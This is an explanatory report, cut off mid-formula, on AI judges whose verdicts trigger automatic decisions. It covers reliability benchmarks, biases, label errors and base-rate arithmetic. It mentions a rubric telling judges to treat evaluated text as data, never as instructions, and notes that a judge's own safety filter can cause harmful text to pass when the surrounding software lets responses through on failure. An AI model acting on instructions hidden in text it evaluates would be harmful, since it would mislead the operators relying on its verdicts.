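# AI judges whose verdicts take effect without human review: reliability, control and accountability

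## How a verdict becomes an automatic decision

An AI judge is a model that evaluates an item against criteria and returns a verdict. The item may be a text, a manufactured product or a person's record. The verdict may be a label such as "pass" or "fail", a score, or a choice between two candidates. People began using language models as judges largely to test other language models. Human raters can apply nuanced criteria but not at scale, and older automatic metrics only measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as a way around both problems, since it works from a rubric in ordinary prose and a new task needs only a new rubric. Manufacturers adopted automated judging separately, using cameras and sensors on the production line.

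An automatic decision is an action software takes because of a verdict, without a person deciding first. For example, a filter blocks an answer, a platform suspends an account, or a machine throws out a tablet.

In a hypothetical tablet factory, software sends each finished batch's test record and photographs to an AI judge. For one batch, the judge returns the label "hold" with a probability of 0.93. The factory has set holds to take effect at 0.90 or higher, so the warehouse system changes the batch's status, stops its shipment and logs the hold. Nobody looks at the batch until a quality manager reads the log entry, perhaps the next morning, and decides whether to lift the hold.

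### Input and criteria

An AI judge can assess only what is in the record it receives. If the dryer's humidity readings are in another database, a fault that shows only there will not trigger a hold, however good the model is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a set of experiments on seven public text collections, found that language-model judges miss defects whose evidence lies outside what they receive. It also found that when software automatically revised the text based on the judges' reports, the revisions introduced new defects, and a system given imprecise reports could end up worse than one that did nothing. The multi-round results suggest that the harm grows with the degree of automation. This evidence concerns text revision, and a hold does not alter a tablet, but it suggests that an automatic action can add its own errors to those of the verdict.

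Even when a judge has all the material it needs, someone has to decide which part it should evaluate. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documents a filter for a gateway, the software through which a company routes its requests to language models. When the filter judges a user's request, it evaluates the latest turn and uses earlier messages only as context. Otherwise, a long, harmless conversation could hide a new request that breaks the rules, or one rejected message could lead the filter to reject every valid message after it.

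The operator next sets the criteria, which a language model receives as written sentences. Mistral, a French AI developer, advises operators in its documentation to define each label in words, spell out what "good" means in their own case, and keep the instructions testable. Li and colleagues told their judges not to favor length or a confident style, and to treat the text under evaluation as data, never as instructions.

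A model that learns from examples takes its criteria from their labels, but somebody still had to choose those criteria. *Development of an Intelligent Tablet Press Machine for the In-Line Detection* (Kim and Han, 2025) describes a prototype press that sorts its own output. Kim and Han counted a tablet as defective if its top split off under test or if the force needed to break it fell outside set limits. The upper limit was 18 kiloponds (a unit of force), and the lower limit was 4.41 kiloponds for mixtures with 0.6% lubricant and 1.74 for those with 2.0%. A judge that learned from these labels incorporates the limits in a form that an operator can no longer read or edit.

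### What different judges return

A generative language model can return a verdict together with written reasons. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Your mental model for AI testing* describes a software test in which a judge model receives a company motto generated by an application and returns PASS or FAIL with a rationale. LiteLLM's filter prompts its judge model for a score from 0 to 100, a reason and a pass or fail on each criterion, plus a weighted overall score. The reasons give a later reviewer something to check, but they don't prove that the verdict is right.

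Reward models return only a number. Developers train them to give preferred answers higher scores, typically for use in training other models. Li and colleagues tested PairRM, which ranks a pair of answers against each other, and Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each answer separately. Neither takes a rubric. A raw reward is not a probability, so Li and colleagues excluded Skywork's scores from their measures of probability quality. An operator who wants to stop items based on a reward score must first use labelled cases to find out how often items with a given score should be stopped.

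A decision model returns only a verdict and label probabilities, with no written reasons. One example is JEV, a hosted service from TypeSafe AI that Li and colleagues studied. A request to JEV contains the material, the instructions and the allowed labels with their meanings. In one synthetic test, the evidence and the claim were both that a supplier had delivered 11 crates, and the labels were "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown". JEV returned 1.0 for "supported" and 0.0 for the other two, and nothing else of substance. It can also answer a yes/no question or place an item on an ordered scale. Li and colleagues concede that such a judge gives users no explanation to audit. They also ran twenty-one downloadable models with the same kind of interface, so this type of judge no longer depends on one vendor.

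Trained classifiers are the narrowest kind of AI judge. Mahmood, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets*, trained twelve image-recognition networks on photographs of single tablets, and each network returns one probability for "normal" and one for "defective". The label "normal" covers only the tablet's appearance, not its dose, its chemistry or how it dissolves. Kim and Han's press uses no camera. Its model works from the compression force, the ejection force and the speed of the machine, and is a random forest, meaning many small decision trees that vote. Either classifier needs new labelled examples before it can apply a new criterion, whereas a language model can be given the criterion in a sentence.

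### Threshold, action and log

The 0.93 in the factory case is the judge's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict being right. That figure may not match how often such verdicts are right. The threshold is the score or confidence a verdict needs to take effect. The operator chooses it, even if it looks like a technical detail.

The effect of raising a threshold depends on the system, so anyone who reads that a company has "raised the threshold" needs to know how that threshold works. LiteLLM's filter blocks whatever scores below 80 by default, so a higher setting blocks more. Mahmood and colleagues flag a tablet when its probability of being defective reaches 0.40, so a higher setting flags fewer. Li and colleagues apply the threshold to a cheap judge's confidence in either verdict. That judge's answer stands at 0.9 or above, and items below that go to a stronger judge.

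A single overall score can also hide a trade-off between criteria. LiteLLM's sample configuration weights helpfulness at 60 and tone at 40. An answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 100 for tone gets 82 overall and passes. A more helpful answer that scores 78 for helpfulness and 80 for tone gets 78.8, so the filter blocks it.

Once a score falls below the threshold, LiteLLM's filter returns an error in place of the answer and attaches the verdicts. If the answer is already streaming to the user, the filter cuts the stream. The operator can instead choose a setting under which the verdict only goes into the log and the answer passes. The judge, the criteria and the score are identical in both settings; one word in a configuration file makes the difference between a measurement and an automatic decision. The default is to block. (If the judge itself fails to answer, the filter lets the response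 through.)

The step from verdict to action can fail independently of the verdict. In Kim and Han's tablet press, a chute sends tablets to a normal or a reject outlet on the model's command. Over seven runs of 100 tablets, the machine sorted as the model directed 99.43% of the time. This figure measures how reliably the machine carried out the model's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were correct. The model's accuracy was 93.7%.

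Whether an automatic decision can be reversed depends on what the action has left intact. A manager can lift a hold, and an application can request a blocked answer again. An inspector can recover a tablet from the reject outlet if the factory keeps rejects apart and logs why each one was rejected.

### Where the person stands

A factory can use an AI judge's verdict on a batch in four ways. The quality manager may decide on every batch herself and treat the verdict as advice, or the judge may propose a hold that she has to confirm before the warehouse system reacts. In both cases, a person acts between the verdict and its consequence. For more speed, the factory can let the hold take effect at once while someone watches a list of current holds and intervenes when one looks odd. It can also involve no one until the batch's owner appeals, which means challenging the hold and getting a fresh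 decision. The hold is an automatic decision only in the last two arrangements.

One AI judge's verdicts can trigger several actions, some automatic and others requiring human approval. A factory could let the judge place holds on batches without human review but still require a person's signature before any batch ships. The signer could then catch a faulty batch that the judge missed. Without the signature requirement, not placing a hold is itself a decision to ship the batch.

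Documented uses include both automatic decisions and verdicts that lead to further review. LiteLLM's filter blocks answers, or requests before they reach the main model, without human review, and Kim and Han's press rejects tablets in the same way. Mahmood and colleagues propose a more limited role, in which flagged tablets would go to further review and the system would support qualified staff without replacing them. In software development, judges are used for regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judges for regression testing and screening, but advises against using them as the final certifier where the stakes are high.

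Other published guidance is similar. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that people review the outputs a judge flags as high-risk, those where its confidence is low, and a random sample of those it passed. It places final accountability with humans. Li and colleagues, who have a low-cost judge of their own, argue against using any automated judge as the sole arbiter of consequential decisions. None of this guidance defines which decisions are consequential. Suspending someone's livelihood probably qualifies, while blocking a chatbot's answer probably doesn't. A decision about a batch of tablets could qualify or not, depending on whether another batch is available.

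### Why nobody looks first

The main reasons to let a verdict take effect without human review are cost and speed. Li and colleagues timed thirteen hosted judges on the same 120 judgments and calculated their cost at September 2026 rates.

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median response | 95% of responses within |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's flagship, at low reasoning effort) | $12.182 | 1.89 s | 3.86 s |
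| JEV (decision model) | $0.044 | 0.15 s | 0.24 s |

The decision model is about 277 times cheaper and 13 times faster than the other judge. The fees are estimated from reported usage, not invoices, and the timings come from one client location, so the ratios are more useful than the exact figures. The two judges also differ in quality on some tasks.

At these prices a company can afford to have a model judge every item. A million verdicts cost about $12,000 from the large model and $44 from the small one, while a person who spent thirty seconds on each item would need more than 8,000 hours. Speed is another reason to skip human review. Kim and Han's press makes up to one tablet a second and must direct each one to an outlet as it leaves the die. No inspector could confirm those verdicts one at a time, and even a single call to GPT-6 Astra would usually come back too late. Decisions to hold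 a whole batch allow more time. A factory that produces a few batches a day could have someone read every verdict, and if it doesn't, the reason is more likely to be staffing or night shifts than a lack of time to review.

### Wrong stops and wrong passes

A judge that can stop things makes two kinds of error. A wrong stop halts, rejects or blocks a sound item; statisticians call it a false positive. A wrong pass lets a faulty item through, a false negative. Kim and Han tested their model on 445 cases that they had kept out of its training, with these results:

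| | Model stops it | Model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tablets (111) | 91 | 20 wrong passes |
| Sound tablets (334) | 8 wrong stops | 326 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the judge stops, here 91 of 111, or 82%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it lets through, here 326 of 334, or 97.6%. The model's overall accuracy was 93.7%, yet it passed 20 of the 111 faulty tablets, nearly one in five. (The paper's running text swaps the labels for the two counts of correct verdicts, 91 and 326, but the rates it reports fit only the arrangement used here.)

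Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Mahmood and colleagues tried five settings between 0.30 and 0.50 on a validation set and scored each with a measure that gives more weight to detecting defects than to avoiding false alarms. They chose 0.40, below even odds, because a missed defect can reach a patient, while a false alarm leads only to a review or a discarded tablet. That ranking is sensible for single tablets but does not apply to everything a judge might stop, because wrongly stopping a person's account harms that person.

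Whether the factory should let its judge hold batches without human review depends on three questions. Are the verdicts right often enough for these batches at this threshold? Can the factory limit a hold and undo it before it does damage? Who is accountable when a sound batch expires in the warehouse, or when a faulty one the judge passed reaches a pharmacy?

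## How often AI judges are wrong, and on what

Kim and Han could count their model's mistakes because a machine can measure a tablet's breaking force. Most of what language-model judges evaluate can't be measured this way. Whether a summary is faithful or a legal argument is sound depends partly on who reads it, so an error rate means little without the researchers' definition of an error.

### What counts as right

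The most reliable way to measure a judge's accuracy is to test it on questions whose answers can be checked without relying on opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or what the answer to a math problem is. JudgeBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers), takes this approach. The judge sees two answers to the same question in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming, and has to pick the correct one. A judge that guesses would get about half of them right.

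Where no such check exists, researchers ask human annotators to label the items and count how often the judge gives the same label. They usually call the result accuracy, but it measures agreement with the annotators, whose labels include mistakes.

Raw agreement also flatters a judge when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that an inspector and an AI judge each call 95% of a factory's batches sound, but pick the other 5% at random. They will agree on 90.5% of batches (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) without either having looked at a tablet. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes this luck:

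kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the inspector and the judge agreed on 97% of batches, with chance agreement at 90.5%, kappa would be (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68.

Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction, by making close agreement look weak. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students whether a model's analyses of human-rights cases contained each of four required steps. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 checks, yet their kappa (a version for more than two raters) was 0.14. Almost every analysis contained almost every step, so chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. Kappa measures only agreement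 beyond chance, so readers need the raw agreement rate as well.

The same study has a good example of accuracy without skill. GPT-5.4 forecast whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of freedom of expression in 22 cases. It was right in 77% of them with two of the prompts and 82% with the third. But the court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a rule that always answered "violation", and therefore never decided for the state, would have matched the first two prompts and got one fewer case right than the third.

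### Seventeen judges on the same items

The comparison that Li and colleagues published from Carnegie Mellon University in September 2026 covers fifteen language-model judges, JEV among them, and two reward models. Its 5,172 judgments include the following:

- 350 pairs from JudgeBench.
- 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers on chat, safety or reasoning.
- 3,000 answers from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Half of the answers carry the label "hallucinated", meaning that they contain something false or invented.
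- 150 replies to multiple-choice questions, where the judge checks the final answer against a trusted one.

The remaining 172 are easy controls. All the language-model judges received the same instructions and returned a verdict with probabilities but no reasons. A failed or malformed reply counted as an error. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort, so the figures may understate how accurate they can be.

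| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 94.3% | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| JEV (decision model) | 78.6% | 92.5% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 92.1% | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 74.3% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
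| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 89.1% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 71.1% | 94.0% | – | – |
| PairRM (reward model) | 54.3% | 65.5% | – | – |

Nearly all of these judges score within a few points of each other on RewardBench, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would choose the cheapest. The differences are larger on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 Astra gets 24 of 350 pairs wrong, JEV gets 75 wrong, and PairRM does little better than chance.

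Within the top group, a higher price does not reliably mean higher accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-6 and is at least as accurate on three of the four tasks. Average accuracy can also mislead. JEV trails GPT-6 by only 1.7 points over all 4,850 items from the three public benchmarks, but the average mostly reflects tasks on which the two are close, because 7% of the items come from JudgeBench, where the gap is wider.

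### Reading a verdict and deriving one

Li and colleagues regrouped the items by the skill they require, adding pairs from a further benchmark, RM-Bench. JEV stays within about two points of GPT-6 wherever the verdict can be read off the text. Examples are whether a passage supports a claim, or which of two replies properly refuses a harmful request. It falls behind where the judge has to work something out:

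| Skill | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Factuality against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| Code | 78.8% | 91.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4% | 95.9% |

A judge's accuracy depends less on the subject than on whether it can read the answer in the text or must work it out. Both judges score 99% or more on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, whose bugs are visible in the text. On JudgeBench's programming pairs, where the judge must trace what the code does, JEV trails the other judge by 21 points. In the tablet factory, a judge might have to compare a recorded humidity reading with a limit stated in the same record, or work out from a week of readings whether the powder could have absorbed too much moisture. A cheap judge that is excellent at the first task may be poor at the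 second.

JEV tends to fail on the items that other judges also get wrong. On the 3,286 items that all thirteen other language-model judges got right, it scored 99.8% and GPT-6 scored 99.7%. On the items that at least ten of the thirteen got wrong, both scored 9.6%, although many of those labels are doubtful. GPT-6's advantage comes from the items in between, which only some models can solve. On items that six to nine of the other judges got wrong, JEV was right 40.8% of the time and GPT-6 56.1%.

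This kind of judge appears to have this weakness regardless of vendor. Of the twenty-one downloadable decision models, five beat JEV on JudgeBench, but the best scored only 82.6%.

### When the answer key is wrong

No judge in the comparison scored above 90% on HaluEval, partly because of problems with the benchmark's labels. Li and colleagues took 990 of their items and found 163 on which JEV or GPT-6 had contradicted the benchmark's label. A team member relabelled these and 20 controls without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Another AI judge, Claude Fable 5.1, made a second pass, and a study author settled the 39 items on which the two differed.

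The labels counted both judges as wrong on 26 of the HaluEval answers. In 24 of these, the evidence did not support the label, nearly always because the benchmark had marked an answer as hallucinated when the evidence supported it. A separate test on HaluEval questions shows how this can happen. The trusted answer to one question was "1930s", and JEV lost a point for accepting the alternative, "the period of Great Depression".

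Bad labels exaggerated the error rates of both JEV and GPT-6 and hid the difference between them. Correcting the labels on the 240 HaluEval answers in the audit cut JEV's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. JEV, the cheap judge, had seemed marginally better than GPT-6, but by the corrected labels it made more than twice as many errors.

The bad labels also affect the two error rates an operator would care about. On the full set, counting hallucinated answers as faulty, JEV had a sensitivity of 80.1% and a specificity of 94.4%, and GPT-6 had 79.6% and 97.1%. Since most of the bad labels marked sound answers as faulty, the real sensitivity of both is probably higher than 80%.

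The audit confirmed that JEV does worse than GPT-6 on JudgeBench. The two judges disagreed on 69 of those pairs, and the human verdict favored GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one, and neither on 11.

Verdicts on RewardBench are less clearly right or wrong. The team member and Claude Fable 5.1 agreed on only 58% of the contested items (kappa 0.29, compared with 0.81 on HaluEval). Which of two chat answers is better is often a matter of taste, so an operator who sets such criteria probably can't use an accuracy figure to settle whether the judge is good.

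The audit mainly covered labels that a judge had disputed, so only the 20 controls could reveal a wrong label that both judges had reproduced. The audit confirmed 18 of the control labels, and the other two were undecidable.

### Judging from memory

HaluEval's question-and-answer items come with evidence, but Li and colleagues also tested three judges on 200 general answers without any. Human annotators had found hallucinations in half of these answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. JEV agreed with the annotators on 53.5% of the answers, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%. With only 200 answers, none of these scores is distinguishable from guessing, yet all three judges were confident, with average probabilities above 0.9.

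The same judges did better on 400 summaries that came with their source documents, agreeing with about 69 to 70% of the labels. The two samples also differ in content and in where their labels came from, so the other sample's lack of a reference may not explain the whole difference.

This result is limited because the judges worked from memory, without a search tool, and the strongest models in the comparison did not take this test. Nobody audited the annotators' labels either, and they come from the same benchmark whose question-and-answer labels had so many mistakes, so some of the disagreement may be due to annotator error. Still, an operator who wants to block false statements automatically would have to show that the judge can recognize them, and these figures do not support that claim when the judge has no source to consult.

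### Style

RM-Bench contains three versions of each right and wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The versions are meant to have the same content, although rewriting can alter details. Li and colleagues used 500 of its prompts and paired right with wrong answers in every combination of styles and in both orders, for 9,000 judgments per judge.

| Judge | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate |
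|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.1% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| JEV | 76.6% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 70.6% | 87.3% | 91.9% |

An answer's style barely affects GPT-6's accuracy. When the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, JEV's accuracy falls by almost nine points and Skywork's by almost seventeen, despite the instruction not to favor length or a confident style. The effect is worst where JEV is already weak. When the wrong answer is more elaborate, JEV trails GPT-6 by 23 points on mathematics and 22 on code, but the two remain level on refusing harmful requests.

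An operator who checks only for a preference for long answers could miss this, because JEV showed no such preference on JudgeBench. In pairs of unequal length, it chose the longer answer 46% of the time, and the longer answer was correct 50% of the time.

Style can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. When the right answer is the more elaborate one, Skywork is the most accurate of the three judges. A judge that favours presentation will therefore score well on a test set in which the good answers are also the best presented.

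### Order, repetition and rewording

An AI judge that compares two answers may favor whichever comes first. Li and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders. On a smaller set of 48 items, they also repeated the request twice and then reworded the criteria without changing their meaning.

| Judge | Verdict changes when order is reversed (RewardBench) | Verdict changes when order is reversed (JudgeBench) | Changes on repetition | Changes on rewording |
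|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0 of 96 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 0 of 96 | 2 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% | 3 of 96 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 2 of 96 | 2 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5 of 96 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0 of 96 | 0 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. GPT-4.1 mini is biased toward the first answer. Its verdict depended on the order in 99 JudgeBench pairs, and in 83 of those it chose whichever answer came first. JEV leaned only slightly toward the second answer. Among the pairs where order changed its verdict, it chose the first answer both times in 14 and the second both times in 25, which looks more like inconsistency on close cases than a position bias.

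A judge that evaluates one item at a time, such as the one in the tablet factory, has no pair to reverse, but repetition and rewording can still affect its verdicts. Even a perfectly repeatable judge can often be wrong. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on every repeat but was wrong on more than a third of JudgeBench. Verdicts can also change over time, as seven of JEV's 350 JudgeBench verdicts did between two rounds of data collection.

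Rewording the criteria changed the verdict on 4 of 48 items, or 8%, though with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Even a low rate matters because operators often edit their criteria, usually to make them clearer, and few would expect a reworded sentence to reverse the verdict on an unchanged item.

### Favoring one's own kind

Researchers also worry about self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor text from its own model or model family. Li and colleagues say early work on language-model judges documented this bias, along with position and verbosity biases, but they did not measure it themselves.

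Raina and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether AI judges favor models from their own developer. They had GPT-5.4 write legal analyses and used GPT-5.5, from the same developer, as one of three judges. They added Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to guard against favoritism. GPT-5.5's average marks for thoroughness and for concision were each within 0.01 of the human average on a five-point scale. DeepSeek was the lenient judge on concision, by 0.44 points. The study covers only one writing model and one set of cases, so it shows only that a shared developer need not produce inflated marks.

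### Screening for harmful or faulty output

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. The study started with 37 general-purpose models and five styles of prompt, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation on 534 items. Six of its eight test sets concerned unwanted output, such as instructions for illegal acts, personal data or text that could damage a brand. The other two asked whether short statements meant the same thing and whether an answer agreed with a reference. When the prompt suited the model, GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B agreed strongly with human labels.

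The results fit the pattern in the Carnegie Mellon comparison better than the difference in tone suggests. In most of these tasks, a judge can read the verdict directly from the text, and even cheap judges do well on tasks of that kind. Biskupski and Kleber limit their claim to basic quality and security assessments.

The measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of stopped items that were faulty. In a first round with about 30 items per test set, large or proprietary models had to average above 0.9 to stay in, and small ones at least 0.85. This removed almost every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A single annotator supplied the labels, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed. The models are also old. The proprietary ones include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5, and the open ones have up to 70 billion parameters. The Carnegie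 Mellon team tested much newer models, but on different items.

Some judges returned no usable verdict. Seven of the 37 models were excluded because they could not reliably produce the simple output format. Biskupski and Kleber then had to exclude o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the texts that the judges were supposed to screen. Filters still occasionally block requests to current models. In the style test, a filter rejected three of GPT-6's requests under a policy on biology.

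A judge's measured accuracy can depend on how calls that return no valid verdict are counted. Qwen3.6 27B scored 72.3% on JudgeBench when these failures were counted as errors, and 87.5% when they were excluded. In live use, a harmful text that triggers the judge's own safety filter could be wrongly passed if the surrounding software, like LiteLLM's filter, lets responses through when the judge fails.

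### Expert work

The harshest result comes from Poland's exam for membership of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment on a set case and need 50 of 100 points to pass. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit the 2025 exam and submitted the models' judgments to the official committee. They then asked GPT-4o to mark the same judgments, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

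| Judgment written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish open model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's highest and lowest marks were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee's. Their marks for language were much closer, with GPT-4o giving each judgment 8 out of 10 and the committee giving 7, 7 and 3. The committee's objections were about the law. The judgments misapplied provisions and in places cited articles that do not exist, which GPT-4o overlooked even though it had been given the correct analysis. GPT-4o did not favour its own developer's model, and gave its highest mark to Claude's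 script.

The sample was only three scripts, and the committee knew that machines had written them, although its members denied that this had affected their marks. Karp and colleagues did not have GPT-4o mark any human candidates, so it may be generous to everyone. But GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 where the experts gave zero, and a gap that large probably reflects a problem with its judging rather than the small sample.

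The same project also produced near-perfect results when GPT-4.1 extracted formal facts from 101 cases, such as whether the appellant had notified the other side or appointed a representative. On average, 98.6% of its yes-or-no answers were correct. Ordinary code then calculated the deadlines. The area of law was the same, and the difference is again between finding something in a document and reasoning from it.

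GPT-4o is several generations behind the best current judges. In August 2026, Raina and colleagues had three much newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mark GPT-5.4's analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. Three law students marked the same analyses against the court's own reasoning. The students and the AI judges agreed on which of three prompts had produced the best analyses overall, but they agreed far less on individual cases. The correlation between each AI judge's marks for thoroughness and the students' average was 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

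The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with chance-corrected agreement on thoroughness of 0.41 against 0.09. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern that differs from the human one. This is a fair warning against taking agreement between models as proof of correctness, but it is weaker evidence that the judges were wrong than it looks. The students agreed so little that their average mark is an unreliable standard, and even an excellent judge could not match it closely. They were also supervised trainees, not independent experts.

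The newer judges did not inflate their marks as GPT-4o did. On thoroughness, all three marked at or slightly below the students' level on average. But the students thought most of the analyses were good, with averages around 4 out of 5, so this study did not test the judges on thoroughly bad work. Li and colleagues did not test specialized professional work. None of these studies shows whether a current AI judge would fail a well-written judgment that relies on nonexistent articles. A company that wants automatic decisions on expert work would have to test the judge with its own bad examples.

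## From error rates to wrong stops and wrong passes

Half the HaluEval answers and a quarter of Kim and Han's test tablets counted as faulty. Few factories or platforms have fault rates near those. When faults are rare, even a judge with high sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in most of its stops, because it evaluates so many more sound items than faulty ones.

### Ten thousand batches

Suppose the tablet factory's judge checks 10,000 batches, of which 1% are faulty. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%.

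| | Judge stops | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty batches | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound batches | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 9,698 batches, an accuracy of 97%, but 297 of its 392 stops are wrong, or about 76%. Its passes are far more reliable, since only about one in 1,900 passed batches is faulty. Overall accuracy doesn't show either of these error rates, and it would rise to 99% if the judge passed every batch.

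Bayes' formula gives the probability that a stopped batch is faulty:

P(faulty | stopped) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of faulty items among all items the judge evaluates. Here the formula gives 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0297), or 24%.

If 10% of the batches were faulty, the same judge would stop 950 faulty batches and 270 sound ones, and pass 50 faulty ones. Only 22% of its stops would then be wrong, but it would pass ten times as many faulty batches. Its accuracy would barely change, at 96.8%.

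The calculation is quicker in odds. A stop multiplies the odds of a fault by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for this judge is 0.95 / 0.03, or about 32. Odds of 1 to 99 become 32 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 become 32 to 9. Half the stops are wrong when the base rate of faults is about 3%.

When faults are rare, the share of stops that are wrong depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising this judge's specificity from 97% to 99% would cut wrong stops from 297 to 99. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would add five correct stops, and 75% of all stops would still be wrong.

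### Rare faults in practice

Scientific conferences have started to screen papers for references that a language model invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as citation checkers on a set in which 54% of the references were faulty, and put the realistic share at about 2%. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying Bayes' formula to the measured rates.

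| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged | Flags that are right, test set | Flags that are right, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 3% |

The checkers rank in the same order in both columns because their order depends only on the ratio between the two error measurements. An operator can therefore choose the most precise judge without knowing the base rate, but needs the base rate to predict how many of its stops will be wrong. The most precise checker here also misses more than half of the faulty references.

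Giving GPT-5.1 access to three bibliographic databases did not improve its precision. It caught 96.7% of the faulty references but also flagged 47.8% of the sound ones, so if 2% of references were faulty, still only 4% of its flags would be right. It tended to flag any reference missing from even one database, although no single database is complete. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must review every flag, since each one amounts to an accusation against a named author. They did not test the newest models, but at the same 2% base rate, any model that caught 95% of faulty references would have to flag fewer than 2% of sound ones for most of its flags to be right.

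Policy violations on a large platform can be rarer still. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to prohibited content. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, about half of the positive labels from a labeler with 99.9% specificity would be wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. It uses these labels only for statistics, not to take action against anyone.

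The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS, a tool courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that 47% of COMPAS's warnings of violent reoffending are right at a base rate of 17.3%, but only 8% at a base rate of 2%. At the lower rate, a court that detained everyone flagged would detain 12.5 people for each offense it prevented. The tool also wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants, so an operator who measures only average specificity can't tell which group is wrongly stopped more often.

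### The threshold that the costs imply

The judge may be worth keeping on even if a high share of its stops are wrong, because one wrong pass may do more harm than stopping many sound batches.

Let p be the probability that a batch is faulty. If the factory stops the batch, it pays for a wrong stop, C_stop, with probability 1 − p. If it passes the batch, it pays for a wrong pass, C_miss, with probability p. Stopping costs less on average when

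(1 − p) × C_stop < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

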